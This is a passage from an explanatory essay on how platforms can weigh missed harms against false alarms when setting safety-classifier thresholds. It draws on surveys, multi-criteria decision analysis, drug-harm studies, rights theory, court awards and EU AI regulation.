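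Their own experiment, with 13 people, also involved comparisons between two senses, such as making a sound seem twice as intense as a light. The order again made no difference for most participants. But they typically ended up at a different level when they went from light to sound and back than when they made the same adjustments using light alone. The researchers think people changed reference points when they changed senses. Comparing one person's fear with an invasion of another's privacy may produce similar inconsistencies, although nobody in these experiments compared moral harms.

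Survey designers can check for this problem with three questions. If respondents rate a threat as 10 times as bad as an insult, and an insult as four times as bad as a wrongly blocked message, they should rate a threat as 40 times as bad as a wrongly blocked message. If they say 20, the operator shouldn't use any of the three numbers as an exact ratio between weights.

### Rating the classifier's decisions

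Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023), in *How do you feel?*, asked people about both kinds of mistake on the same scale. They showed 160 people, 24 of them in a pilot, tweets that an imaginary platform had correctly or wrongly flagged as hateful, correctly or wrongly left alone, or passed to a human moderator. Participants said whether they agreed with each decision and how strongly. Half could use any number, and the other half used a scale that stopped at 100. The researchers divided each person's open-ended answers by that person's largest answer, which keeps the ratios between the answers.

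On the open-ended scale, the average values were:

| Decision | Value |
|---|---|
| Correctly leaving a harmless post alone | +36.32 |
| Correctly flagging a hateful post | +18.15 |
| Passing a post to a moderator | −4.82 |
| False alarm | −16.69 |
| Miss | −28.08 |

If only mistakes count, k is 28.08/16.69, or about 1.7, and the threshold is 0.37. If correct decisions also earn credit, the threshold is H/(H + B). H is the difference between leaving a harmless post alone and flagging it, which is 36.32 + 16.69, or 53.01. B is the difference between flagging a hateful post and missing it, which is 18.15 + 28.08, or 46.23. The threshold is then 0.53. With the answers from the capped scale, the threshold is 0.45 without credit and 0.50 with it.

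The threshold rises because participants valued leaving a harmless post alone twice as much as flagging a hateful one. Lammerts and colleagues suggest that people disagreed more about which posts were hateful. Participants who thought a "hateful" tweet was harmless would object to flagging it, which would lower the average value of flagging. So the 0.53 may partly reflect disagreement about these particular tweets rather than how much people value correct decisions.

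The paper's discussion also contradicts its results. It concludes that users would rather put up with hate speech than see an innocent person punished, and cites the legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, the maxim implies a k of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.91. But in the results table, a miss is rated worse than a false alarm on both scales, and the discussion's own ranking of outcomes has the same order. The table is the better guide, so an operator who read only the discussion would set the threshold too high.

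Credit for correct decisions has an even larger effect on human review. Without it, and with perfect reviewers, posts should go to review under the earlier formulas if they have between a 17% and a 71% chance of being hateful. When the researchers included credit, their models did best by sending almost nothing to moderators, because the calculation credited correct decisions by the classifier but not by moderators. If both receive the same credit, the range for review widens to between 10% and 91%.

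These values are uncertain because only 68 people used each scale. Participants using the open-ended scale agreed closely with one another about how bad misses were, less about false alarms, and less than chance would predict about passing posts to moderators. The survey's ratings are therefore least reliable for false alarms and review, which an operator needs to weigh just as much as misses. The survey also measured how much people agreed with a decision, which may not be proportional to the harm the decision does.

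In an experiment with 364 people, Freel (2025) varied how serious an AI image classifier's false alarms were and studied how they affected trust in the system, but did not ask participants how bad each one was.

### Asking what the platform should do

Some researchers ask people to act as moderators instead of giving numerical ratings. In *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023) ran a conjoint experiment in which 2,564 Americans each judged 16 cases. Every case described an account that had posted misinformation, and respondents decided whether to remove the posts and whether to punish the account. Details such as the topic, the consequences and whether it was a repeat offence varied at random, which shows how much each detail affects the decision.

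Respondents chose to remove the posts in 58% of cases about climate change denial and 71% of cases about Holocaust denial. Severe consequences, such as five deaths in a violent demonstration, made removal 9 percentage points more likely than no consequences, a smaller effect than the 13-point difference between the two topics. Severe consequences had a larger effect on decisions to suspend the account, making suspension 19 points more likely. A repeat offence made suspension 17 points more likely.

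Kozyreva and colleagues see this as support for judging moderation by its consequences. But nine points is a small effect for several deaths, and respondents paid little attention to the account's follower count. The follower result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the case already stated the consequences. Political values mattered a great deal, with Democrats mostly choosing to remove the posts and Republicans evenly divided on three of the four topics.

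These percentages can't serve as weights, because they count the people who would remove a post without measuring how strongly each person feels. If 71% would remove one post and 58% another, the first isn't necessarily 1.2 times as harmful. A post that everyone narrowly favours removing would score higher than one that half the public feels passionately about removing. The experiment also contained no false alarms, because every post was false or misleading and respondents knew exactly what harm had followed.

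Other experiments confirm the broad pattern but don't supply a ratio. Munzert and colleagues found that people were 55 percentage points more likely to want a platform to act against posts advocating extreme violence than against mildly discriminatory ones. Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026), in *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, showed 13,475 people in ten countries a post that called for punishing "those filthy animals". Support for removing it or suspending the account ranged from 56% in the United States to 82% in France. In every country, people who put protection from harm above free speech were more likely to support this. The higher support in France may therefore mean that the French think the post is worse, or that they object less to restricting speech. A threshold depends on both judgements, but an operator who combined these results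 with a separate weight for restricting speech would count attitudes to free speech twice.

A survey could instead ask about the threshold directly, by having respondents weigh both mistakes at once. For example, it could describe 100 similar messages, of which 20 are real threats and 80 are jokes, and ask whether the platform should remove all of them or none. If half of the respondents would remove them all when 20 are threats, but fewer would when the number is lower, the typical respondent's threshold is 0.2 and the implied k is 4. Respondents wouldn't have to think in ratios or name a sum of money. But for the worst harms the threshold might be one in 100 or one in 1,000, and people may hardly notice the difference, like the respondents who gave the same price for saving 2,000 birds as for 200,000.

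## How can harms without a common unit be weighed together?

Anyone who rates a whole mistake on a single scale has to combine fear, lost privacy, lost trust and silenced speech in their head, and nobody else can check how they did it. In multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), a panel instead scores each mistake separately for every kind of harm, decides how much each kind matters and adds up the weighted scores. The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD), which advises the British government, calls the resulting unit "preference value" in *Consideration of the use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, and compares its role to that of money in cost-benefit analysis.

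### From four criteria to a threshold

Suppose a platform needs a threshold for removing posts that may be threats. Its panel first chooses the criteria, here distress, privacy, trust and expression. ACMD lists several tests for these criteria. They should cover every important harm without counting any twice, and the panel should be able to score each one without knowing the scores on the others. According to the British government guide *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a common sign that the criteria fail the last test is that people asked for a score reply that it depends on another criterion.

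The panel then scores both mistakes on each criterion, from 0 for no harm to 100 for a worst case it described in advance. Each extra point has to add the same amount of harm, so 50 means half as bad as 100. In this example, a missed threat scores 20 on privacy because some threats reveal the target's address, and 10 on expression because some targets stop posting.

Next, the panel chooses swing weights. It imagines each criterion going from 0 to 100, decides which of these swings matters most, and gives that criterion, here distress, a weight of 100. The panel thinks the swing in privacy matters 80% as much, so privacy gets 80. Trust gets 40 and expression 30. The panel then divides each weight by their sum, 250, to turn the weights into shares.

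| Criterion | Swing weight | Share | Missed threat | Wrongly removed post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | 100 | 0.40 | 90 | 15 |
| Privacy | 80 | 0.32 | 20 | 5 |
| Trust | 40 | 0.16 | 50 | 40 |
| Expression | 30 | 0.12 | 10 | 90 |
| Weighted total | | | 51.6 | 24.8 |

Each total is the sum of the scores, each multiplied by its share. The cost ratio k is 51.6/24.8, or about 2.1, and the threshold is 0.32.

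Finally, the panel changes the weights to see how much the answer depends on them. If a member who cares more about free speech persuades the others to raise the weight on expression to 100, the totals become 42.5 for a missed threat and 39.1 for a wrongly removed post, and the threshold rises to 0.48. If the weight is zero, the threshold falls to 0.22. The weight would have to reach about 114, nearly four times the original, for a wrongly removed post to be as bad as a missed threat.

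A swing weight is a ratio, so people's difficulty with thinking in ratios affects this method too. Panels can give ranges instead of exact weights. *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021) describes an invasive species study in which an expert gave ranges and the analysts only had to check the most extreme combinations of weights. Suppose the platform's panel keeps distress at 100 but can agree only that privacy lies between 40 and 80, trust between 20 and 60, and expression between 30 and 100. The threshold then lies between 0.31 and 0.49. Posts that score outside this range get the same treatment under any weights the panel considers possible, so its disagreement matters only for posts inside the range.

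### Why a weight needs a range

The question "How important is privacy compared with distress?" has no definite answer. ACMD explains this with temperature. A rise from 0 to 100 degrees Fahrenheit is smaller than a rise from 0 to 100 degrees Celsius, so comparing the two scales requires knowing how big a degree is on each. The British guide gives the example of a family choosing a car. Safety matters a great deal to them, but if all the cars on their list are about equally safe, it should have little weight in the choice.

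The same mistake can distort a threshold. Suppose a panel member notes that some harassment campaigns last for years, and the panel redefines 100 on the distress scale as something twice as bad as before. The distress scores halve, to 45 for the missed threat and 7.5 for the removed post. The swing from 0 to 100 is now twice as large, so its weight should double to 200, which leaves the threshold at 0.32. But if the panel keeps the weight at 100 because it considers distress as important as before, the threshold rises to 0.39, although nobody has changed their mind about how bad the missed threat or the removed post is.

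People can rank criteria differently depending on how they are asked about them. *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA) Models in Health Technology Assessment of Orphan Drugs*, a review of methods for judging treatments for rare diseases, describes a study by Fedyaeva and colleagues in which 25 Russian healthcare decision-makers rated the importance of ten criteria directly and also assigned them swing weights. The two methods produced different rankings.

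### What zero has to mean

Many uses of MCDA put zero somewhere other than "no harm". The British guide gives 0 to the worst option on each criterion and 100 to the best. This works for choosing between options, because the choice depends only on the differences between their totals. But a cost ratio also depends on where zero is set.

If the platform's panel gave 0 to the less harmful mistake on each criterion, the totals would leave out the harm that both mistakes cause. For example, a missed threat and a wrongly removed post each damage trust by at least 40 points. Across the four criteria, this shared harm adds 15.2 points to each total. Without it, and with the weights correctly adjusted to the shorter ranges, the totals are 36.4 and 9.6. They still differ by 26.8, but k rises from 2.1 to 3.8 and the threshold falls from 0.32 to 0.21.

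The panel could avoid the problem by scoring all four possible outcomes, including correctly removing a threat and correctly leaving a harmless post alone, and then using the formula H/(H + B). H and B are both differences between scores, so moving the scale's zero point doesn't change them, but the panel has to produce twice as many scores.

### Ranking drugs by harm

The best-known use of multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) on harms with no common unit is a study in *The Lancet*. *Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010) compared 20 drugs on 16 criteria that the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD) had chosen the year before. Nine criteria covered harm to users, such as death, dependence and lost relationships, and seven covered harm to others, such as injury, crime and damage to families. Members of the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs and two outside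 specialists in legal highs scored the drugs in a one-day workshop. On each criterion, they gave the most harmful drug 100 and scored the rest relative to it, with 0 meaning no harm.

To set the weights, the panel considered how big the difference between 0 and 100 was on each criterion and how much that difference mattered to them. Among the physical harms to users, they gave a weight of 100 to shortening life indirectly, for example through car crashes or lung cancer, because they judged that the difference there mattered most. They gave 80 to the risk of dying directly from the drug. After comparing the groups of criteria, they gave 46% of the total weight to harm to users and 54% to harm to others. Economic cost had the largest single weight, at 12.8%.

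Alcohol scored highest, with 72 points out of 100, followed by heroin with 55 and crack cocaine with 54. Crack did the most harm to users, but alcohol did more than twice as much harm to others as any other drug. The scores had almost no correlation (0.04) with the drugs' legal classification in Britain.

The scoring method also spread the drugs much further apart than in a 2007 study, which averaged experts' four-point ratings without weights. The most harmful drug scored about three times as high as the least harmful in the 2007 study, and about 14 times as high in the later *Lancet* study. Some of the criteria and drugs had also changed, but Nutt and colleagues attribute much of the wider spread to the new scale, which can express large ratios.

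Some of the panel's scores could be checked against outside data. For five drugs, its scores for the risk of dying directly from the drug had a correlation of at least 0.98 with figures from death certificates. The weights could not be checked this way, so they were tested by calculating how far each would have to move to change the ranking. Crack would overtake alcohol if the weight on harm to users rose from 46% to nearly 70%. Heroin would overtake alcohol if the weight on either direct or indirect deaths rose by more than 15 percentage points, and tobacco would if the weight on direct physical damage rose from about 4% to just over 70%.

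That is reassuring for a ranking, but a threshold depends on the ratio between the scores, which is less stable. If the weight on harm to users rises halfway, to 58%, alcohol still ranks first, but its score falls from 1.33 times that of crack to about 1.15 times. Similarly, an operator who tests only whether a miss remains worse than a false alarm could overlook a large change in k.

### Objections to the drug scores

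Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011), in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, argue that experts have no special authority over the weights given to different harms. Toxicologists may know how many people a drug kills, but they can't work out from that how much a death should count compared with a crime, and their values may not be the public's. Nutt and colleagues had already accepted that the weights were judgements. They thought the best source was a group of experts working towards agreement, and planned to try getting weights from other panels and the general public.

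A later American study comes closer to the critics' position. Broman, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *US drug policy does not align with experts' rankings of drug harms*, state that "data cannot provide weights" and recommend consulting the public on the weights. Phillips, who had helped run the British study, led the workshop and co-wrote the paper.

Caulkins and colleagues also point out that the *Lancet* panel scored most harms to others for the whole country, but harms to users per person. This explains why tobacco, with 8.5 million British smokers, scored only about a third more than the sedative GHB, which about 50,000 people used. The two drugs had similar scores for harm to users, and the number of smokers barely affected the total. Phillips told the American panel that earlier studies had counted both the severity of harm to each user and the number of users. But the ACMD report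 describes the criteria for users as measuring individual harm, which supports Caulkins and colleagues' reading.

A panel setting k could easily make the same mistake. It has to compare one missed threat with one wrongly removed post. If it scores the distress of a single target but the trust lost across the whole platform, the total mixes the harm from one error with the harm from all of them.

Adding up the scores also assumes that how much one harm matters doesn't depend on the others. Caulkins and colleagues think drug dependence violates this assumption. Dependence on something harmless is not much of a problem, and neither is a deadly poison that nobody wants to take, but a drug that is both addictive and deadly is far worse than the sum would suggest. Similarly, in a service that supports people in crisis, losing a user's trust probably matters much more if she is in serious distress,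 because she may then stop asking for help. A panel could account for this by adding a term that multiplies the two scores, but this would require another weight and make the scoring harder to explain.

Their broadest objection is that governments choose between policies rather than between drugs. Alcohol may be the most harmful drug, but banning it wouldn't remove all the harm and might create more. A panel setting a classifier's threshold would make a similar mistake if it counted harm that acting wouldn't have prevented. It avoids this by scoring all four outcomes.

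Several of the same researchers later applied MCDA to policies. In *A new approach to formulating and appraising drug policy*, Rogeberg, Bergsvik and colleagues report how a panel that included Nutt and Phillips compared prohibition, decriminalisation, state control and a free market on 27 criteria. For alcohol, state control scored 76 out of 100, decriminalisation 51, a free market 43 and prohibition 41. A trial run four months earlier, before the panel refined its criteria, had produced similar scores, except that prohibition scored higher than the free market. Roughly tripling the weight on health would have given prohibition the highest score for alcohol.

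Caulkins and colleagues prefer to show decision-makers a table of the separate harms without a total. A platform could do this by listing, for each setting of its classifier, how many people would receive threats, lose posts or have a stranger read their messages. The table would inform the choice, but the platform would still have to weigh the harms against each other. In the million-conversation example, a company that picks setting B from such a table has acted as if k were between about 22 and 100.

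### Overlapping criteria

The drug studies show how easily criteria overlap. In the *Lancet* study, crime is a criterion with 10.2% of the weight, but the definition of economic cost also includes the cost of crime, police and prisons. A panel could keep the two separate by scoring only victims' suffering under crime and only money under economic cost, but it would have to do so deliberately.

Distress is the harm a platform is most likely to count twice. If the panel added "fear" as a fifth criterion, with the same weight and scores as distress, the threshold in the example would fall from 0.32 to 0.26. The double counting is less obvious when panel members score privacy by imagining how upset people would be to learn that a stranger had read their messages. This counts the distress under both criteria and leaves out intrusions that nobody discovers.

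Two criteria can be correlated without measuring the same thing. For example, missed threats may usually cause both distress and lost trust, but these are different harms. The British guide advises against dropping a criterion merely because its scores are correlated with another's, unless one clearly causes the other.

### Choosing the panel

Of the 45 people invited to join the American drug study, some through its organisers' own contacts, 17 took part. Three had personal experience of problem drug use and recovery, but all three worked in universities. Broman and colleagues acknowledge that people with current drug problems might see the harms differently. The closest equivalent for a platform would be to ask only its own safety staff, leaving out people who receive threats and people whose posts it wrongly removes.

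Different panels have given broadly similar results. *European rating of drug harms* reports scores of 72 for alcohol, 55 for heroin and 50 for crack, almost the same as the British scores. The correlation between the American and British scores was 0.87. In *Differences between users' and addiction medicine experts' harm and benefit assessments*, applying the European experts' weights changed drug users' and doctors' rankings of the drugs only slightly.

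Panels that agree on the order of harms can still disagree about the ratios. The British panel found alcohol 1.3 times as harmful as heroin. The American panel gave alcohol 73 and heroin 82, a ratio of 0.9, and put fentanyl first with 90. The countries' drug problems differ, so both panels could be right. They also weren't fully independent, since the American panel started from the British criteria and Phillips was involved in both.

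When the American panel members were within five points of agreement, Phillips suggested taking the median, because in his experience such small differences don't affect the overall results. They may not affect a ranking of drugs, but they do affect k. If every score in the threat example could be wrong by five points, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.39.

The problem is much worse when false alarms are mild. Suppose a panel gives a missed crisis a total of 60 and a needless message about crisis support a total of 1. Then k is 60, and the chatbot service in the earlier example should choose setting B. If the message had scored 3, k would be 20 and the service should choose C, and if it had scored 0.5, k would be 120 and the service should choose A. A scale from 0 to 100 is too coarse for this comparison, so the panel should ask directly how many needless messages would be as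 bad as one missed crisis.

### Pairwise comparisons and outranking

In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), panel members compare two criteria at a time, usually on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose they say that distress is three times as important as trust, trust is twice as important as expression, and distress is four times as important as expression. The first two answers imply that the third should be six times. AHP finds the weights that best fit the answers, here 62% for distress, 24% for trust and 14% for expression, and measures how inconsistent the answers are. This check is useful, but panel members still compare the criteria without being told how much harm each one covers, which brings back the problem of weights without ranges.

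Adding a third option can also change how AHP ranks the first two, which critics call rank reversal. *Multi-criteria analysis*, a British government manual, says that many people consider this incompatible with rational choice. Rank reversal happens because the original form of AHP divides a fixed total among the options on each criterion.

The threat example shows the effect, with expression weighted at 100 and if the panel's comparisons of the two mistakes match its scores. On distress, the missed threat gets 90/105 of the total and the removed post gets 15/105. After weighting, the missed threat comes out worse, by 0.57 to 0.43. The panel then adds a missed harassment campaign, which scores 100 on distress, 90 on privacy, 60 on trust and 10 on expression. This greatly reduces the missed threat's shares of distress and privacy, but only slightly reduces the removed post's share of expression.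 The missed threat now gets 0.25 and the removed post 0.32, so the threshold rises from 0.43 to 0.56, although the panel's opinion of both mistakes hasn't changed. Fixed scales from 0 to 100 prevent this, as long as the panel doesn't redefine the 100 whenever it considers a new mistake.

Outranking methods don't assume that enough of one harm can always outweigh another. Adapted to mistakes, the rule would count one mistake as worse than another if it does more harm on criteria that together carry enough weight, and if the other mistake isn't far worse on any single criterion. Suppose the platform requires 70% of the weight and defines "far worse" as a gap of more than 70 points. With the original weights, the missed threat is worse on distress, privacy and trust, which together carry 88% of the weight. But the removed post is 80 points worse on expression, so the two mistakes are incomparable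 under this rule. If "far worse" meant a gap of more than 85 points, the missed threat would count as worse overall.

The manual criticises outranking mainly because these cut-offs are rather arbitrary. Outranking is also hard to use for setting a threshold, because even a clear result shows only which mistake is worse and gives no value for k. It is more useful for comparing whole settings of a classifier. A platform could use it to reject any setting that does very badly on one criterion, such as one that would have staff read too many private chats. This comes close to setting a limit on privacy intrusions instead of weighing them against other harms.

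### Applications to online and AI harms

Researchers have applied parts of this approach to AI. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) uses AHP to rank attacks on machine-learning systems. Experts compared the features that make an attack severe. The researchers checked how consistent each expert was and how well the experts agreed, then calculated a severity score for each attack.

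*AI Harmonics* (2025) avoids numerical weights and ranks types of AI harm using only the order of their severity. The rankings stayed stable when the researchers changed that order or added errors to the data. This could help a company decide which harms to work on first, but it doesn't show how many times worse one harm is than another, which is needed to set a classifier's threshold.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses one five-level scale, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", for different kinds of harm. The description of each level covers physical harm, damage to infrastructure, financial loss, and effects on rights, democracy and wellbeing. Whoever writes such descriptions is already weighing the harms, because putting a certain financial loss and a certain rights violation at the same level treats them as equally bad. A company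 that uses such a scale should therefore examine the descriptions as carefully as a panel would examine its swing weights.

Developers can also build the weights into software. SafetyAnalyst, a system that classifies prompts, learns its weights from labelled examples rather than getting them from a panel. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) simulates automated moderators with several weighted objectives, including keeping the response proportionate to the offence. When that objective had a low weight, the moderators often chose actions outside the range of severity considered ideal, and sometimes acted too leniently. A weight that gives a sensible threshold for hiding a post may give a poor one for banning its author, so a platform that can warn, hide, suspend or ban needs scores for each action.

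## Can a rights infringement be given a price, or only a limit?

If a company only weighs privacy against benefits, a large enough benefit can justify its staff reading any number of private chats. A cap on how many chats they may read would hold however much the company could gain by exceeding it. Some philosophers think rights deserve this stronger protection, because they believe no weight can capture what is wrong with infringing one.

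Their argument is easier to test on a case where a false alarm infringes a right. Suppose the service that screens a million conversations a day stops showing flagged users a message and instead has a member of staff read each flagged conversation and offer help if the user is in distress. The three settings have the same error rates as before, but a false alarm now means that a stranger reads the private chat of someone who is not in distress.

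### The case against a price

The argument for setting only a limit starts from Robert Nozick's claim in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights are "side constraints" on what others may do, rather than goods for them to maximise. Suppose a company could stop hackers from reading five users' messages by reading one innocent user's messages itself. Doing so would reduce the number of infringements, but Nozick would forbid it because the company would be using one person for the benefit of others, and she has only one life and gets nothing in return.

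Rights and other values may have no exchange rate. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz called two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good either. Suppose a company can't say whether missing one person in distress is worse than needlessly reading 50 chats. If the two were equally bad, needlessly reading only 49 would be less bad than missing the person. If the company still can't say which is worse, the two were never equal, and the exchange rate isn't 50 to 1. Raz also thought that refusing to trade some goods is part of having them, so someone who would sell a friendship doesn't really have one. Likewise, a company that would read chats whenever the benefit was large enough may not be offering confidentiality at all.

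Finally, compensation doesn't undo a wrong. If the company reads the woman's chat about her marriage and then pays her enough to leave her no worse off, it has still read the chat without her permission. She could have refused an offer made beforehand, but compensation comes after the company has made the choice for her, and she gets no compensation if she never finds out.

### Replies

A company setting a classifier's threshold usually has to choose between different risks of infringing somebody's rights, not between infringing a right and respecting it. Nozick asked how small the chance of violating a right has to be before people may take it. If it has to be zero, the company can't run any detector, since even setting C opens 998 harmless conversations a day. If some risk is allowed, the company needs a way to decide how much, and the idea of a side constraint doesn't supply one. Nozick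 also left open whether people may break a constraint to prevent a catastrophe.

The people a detector protects may also have rights. Nozick could answer that a company infringes a right when it reads a chat, but not when it fails to stop a stranger's threat. That answer is less convincing when the company's own product does the damage, as in the case of Allan Brooks and ChatGPT.

Incommensurability may also be less of a problem for k than it seems. Ruth Chang argued in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that we can compare two things without ranking them or calling them equal. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and a slightly more creative Mozart wouldn't change that, but both were more creative than a bad painter. She calls such things "on a par". For a threshold, parity means that k is a range instead of a number. A company might be sure that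 missing one person is worse than needlessly reading 25 chats and not as bad as needlessly reading 90, but be unable to narrow it down further. Setting B is the best choice for any k between about 22 and 100, which covers that whole range, so the company should still choose it.

Paying for an infringement doesn't make it permissible, but some infringements are still worse than others. For example, reading a thousand chats is worse than reading one. An operator can therefore give an infringement a weight without believing that the company may infringe the right as long as it pays.

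The most common reply is that every threshold already trades rights at some rate. By choosing B over C, the company accepts about 22 needless readings for each extra person it reaches, even if no one has calculated that rate. Even switching the detector off implies that k is below about 1.

A defender of limits can accept this arithmetic and still deny that it reveals a price. We could calculate the value of a life implied by a town's speed limit, but the council may never have thought in those terms, and might keep the limit even if the calculation came out differently. The implied value is a result of the decision, not the reason for it. We can tell whether a company is using a price or a limit only when the facts change and the two call for different thresholds.

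### What courts award

Courts put sums of money on infringements without treating the right as something for sale. British employment tribunals, for example, compensate victims of discrimination for injured feelings. Moore Barlow's *Vento bands update for 2026/2027* explains that the Court of Appeal introduced three bands to make awards fairer and more consistent, and that tribunals consider them separately from any financial loss. Employment Tribunals' *Employment Tribunal awards for injury to feelings and psychiatric injury* (2026) sets the bands for claims brought since 6 April 2026:

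| Band | Award |
|---|---|
| Less serious cases | £1,300 to £12,600 |
| Serious cases | £12,600 to £37,700 |
| Most serious cases | £37,700 to £62,900 |

Awards can exceed £62,900 in the most exceptional cases. The law firm MFMac (2026) says the top band is for cases such as a lengthy campaign of racial or sexual harassment. It adds that the bands are not prescriptive and that a single incident may belong in the middle one. The highest ordinary award is about 48 times the lowest, so judges can express large ratios between harms, unlike people who rate harms from one to five.

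Awards for intrusions on privacy are much less consistent. In 2015, an English judge awarded victims of phone hacking by Mirror newspapers damages for losing control of their private information, in addition to damages for distress. In 2021, however, the UK Supreme Court rejected a claim against Google on behalf of about four million iPhone users, because the data protection law that applied to the case gave no compensation without proof of material damage or distress. In a 2024 case about strangers harvesting data from Facebook profiles, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that losing control of personal data is itself a form of damage, and suggested €100 in compensation.

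These differences are large enough to change a threshold. Suppose an operator values the harm of a missed harassment campaign at £37,700, the lowest award in the top band. If it values the harm of a needlessly opened chat at £1,300, the lowest award for injured feelings, k is 29 and the operator should choose B. If it values that harm at €100, k is over 400 and the operator should choose A. Courts also compensate only for infringements that somebody discovers and can prove, and their awards cover all the harm done, including harm that a detector could not have prevented.

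### Grading without money

Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should judge the severity of an infringement by its scale (how grave it is), scope (how many people it affects) and irremediability (any limits on restoring them to their earlier position). Irremediability distinguishes false alarms that might otherwise get the same weight in k. A platform can restore a wrongly removed post, though perhaps too late to matter, but it cannot undo a reviewer's reading of a chat. Scope needs care, because k compares one miss with one false alarm.

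European courts use a proportionality test when a measure interferes with a right. They ask whether the measure has a legal basis and a legitimate aim, whether it helps to achieve that aim, whether something less intrusive would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the interference. The question about less intrusive means can rule out an option without an exchange rate. If an automatic message about crisis support helps as many distressed users as a reviewer would, the company shouldn't have anyone read their chats, whatever k is. But this question can't settle the choice between settings A, B and C, because the settings that catch more people also intrude more. To choose between them, a court has to weigh the benefit against the interference, which courts do without publishing a rate.

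The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI filters. It amends the AI Act to ban, from 2 December 2026, systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. If a system isn't meant to produce such images but foreseeably can, its provider must have reasonable and adequate safeguards, which may include content classifiers and abuse detection. According to the preamble, the ban interferes with freedom of expression but is proportionate because it covers only realistic depictions, exempts consensual ones and requires only reasonable safeguards. The preamble also says that safeguards should prevent the images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood, but it gives no acceptable rate for misses or false alarms, so each provider has to set its own threshold.

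Under the AI Act, public bodies and private providers of public services will also have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which covers how a system could affect people's rights, before using certain high-risk systems (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 27*). So will companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the new regulation postponed it to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The European Commission is inviting comments on a draft questionnaire for these assessments (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). Content moderation isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so most private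 platforms and chatbot companies won't have to assess their safety classifiers this way.

People setting classifier thresholds could still borrow methods from fundamental rights impact assessments. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) advises EU-funded researchers, though it isn't official EU guidance, and places these assessments in a tradition that began with the UN principles. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method for these researchers that grades likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numerical scores or averaging across rights. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) describes a tool from Catalonia's data protection authority that similarly rates four risk indicators for each right affected.

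Refusing to average prevents a company from offsetting a severe intrusion on privacy with good results for free expression. It also means the assessment can't produce k. An assessor who finds a severe and likely effect on privacy can demand that the company reduce it, and would naturally write that demand as a limit.

The new regulation lets companies reuse parts of their data protection assessments. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European digital rights groups, warns that some may skip the wider assessment. Data protection assessments tend to concentrate on data security, but a filter can wrongly silence people without any security failure.

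### Catching as much as a limit allows

A company that wants a limit can leave out k and instead try to catch as many distressed users as possible while flagging no more than 1% of harmless conversations. Statisticians call this Neyman-Pearson classification. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, define it as minimising one error rate while keeping the other below a chosen level. If the classifier is calibrated, the solution is still a threshold, which the company lowers until 1% of harmless conversations score above it.

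In the example, setting A's false-alarm rate of 5% exceeds the limit. B and C both comply, and the company chooses B because it catches more people than C.

The limit implies a cost ratio, k, called its shadow price. If the threshold that meets the limit is 0.02, the company is acting as if k were 49, because 1/(1 + 49) is 0.02. Because there are only three settings to choose from, each limit implies a range for k. A 1% limit implies a k between about 22 and 100, a 0.1% limit selects C and implies a k below 22, and a 5% limit selects A and implies a k above 100. People may pick 1% because it is a round number, but they are still choosing a range for k.

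### When distress becomes more common

Suppose a disaster makes acute distress ten times as common, so that 20,000 of the million conversations involve it. At the same error rates, moving from B to A catches 4,000 more people and opens 39,200 more harmless chats, or about ten for each additional person caught, down from 100. The boundaries between the settings fall to k values of about 2 and 10. A company that weighs harm at a k of 50 moves to A, while one that holds the 1% limit stays at B. If distress instead becomes ten times rarer, the first company moves to C and the second still stays at B.

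| Distressed conversations a day | Choice with k = 50 | Harmless chats opened | Choice with a 1% limit | Harmless chats opened | k implied by the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | C | 1,000 | B | 9,998 | 225 to 1,000 |
| 2,000 | B | 9,980 | B | 9,980 | 22 to 100 |
| 20,000 | A | 49,000 | B | 9,800 | 2 to 10 |

At the company that sets a price on privacy infringements, a harmless user's chance of having a stranger read her conversation rises from 1% to 5% after the disaster, though nothing about her or her conversation has changed. A right to privacy that weakens whenever other people are in more trouble isn't much of a right, which is a good reason to prefer the limit.

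However, a fixed k also protects something that looks like a right, because it sets a fixed standard of suspicion. A company with a k of 50 reads a chat only if there is at least about a 2% chance of distress. Rules about searches often work this way, and OpenAI's condition for calling the police, an imminent and credible risk, is also a standard of evidence. When distress becomes ten times as common, a chat that had a 2% chance of involving it has a 17% chance. The company with a limit may have to ignore that chat, although the case for reading it is now far stronger.

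The limit does worst when distress is rare. The company still opens almost 10,000 harmless chats a day, because the rule requires it to catch as many people as the limit allows, and it accepts about 225 needless readings for each extra person it reaches. A company that uses its whole allowance is treating the limit as a budget, whereas Nozick's side constraints forbid certain acts without requiring anyone to come as close as possible to breaking them.

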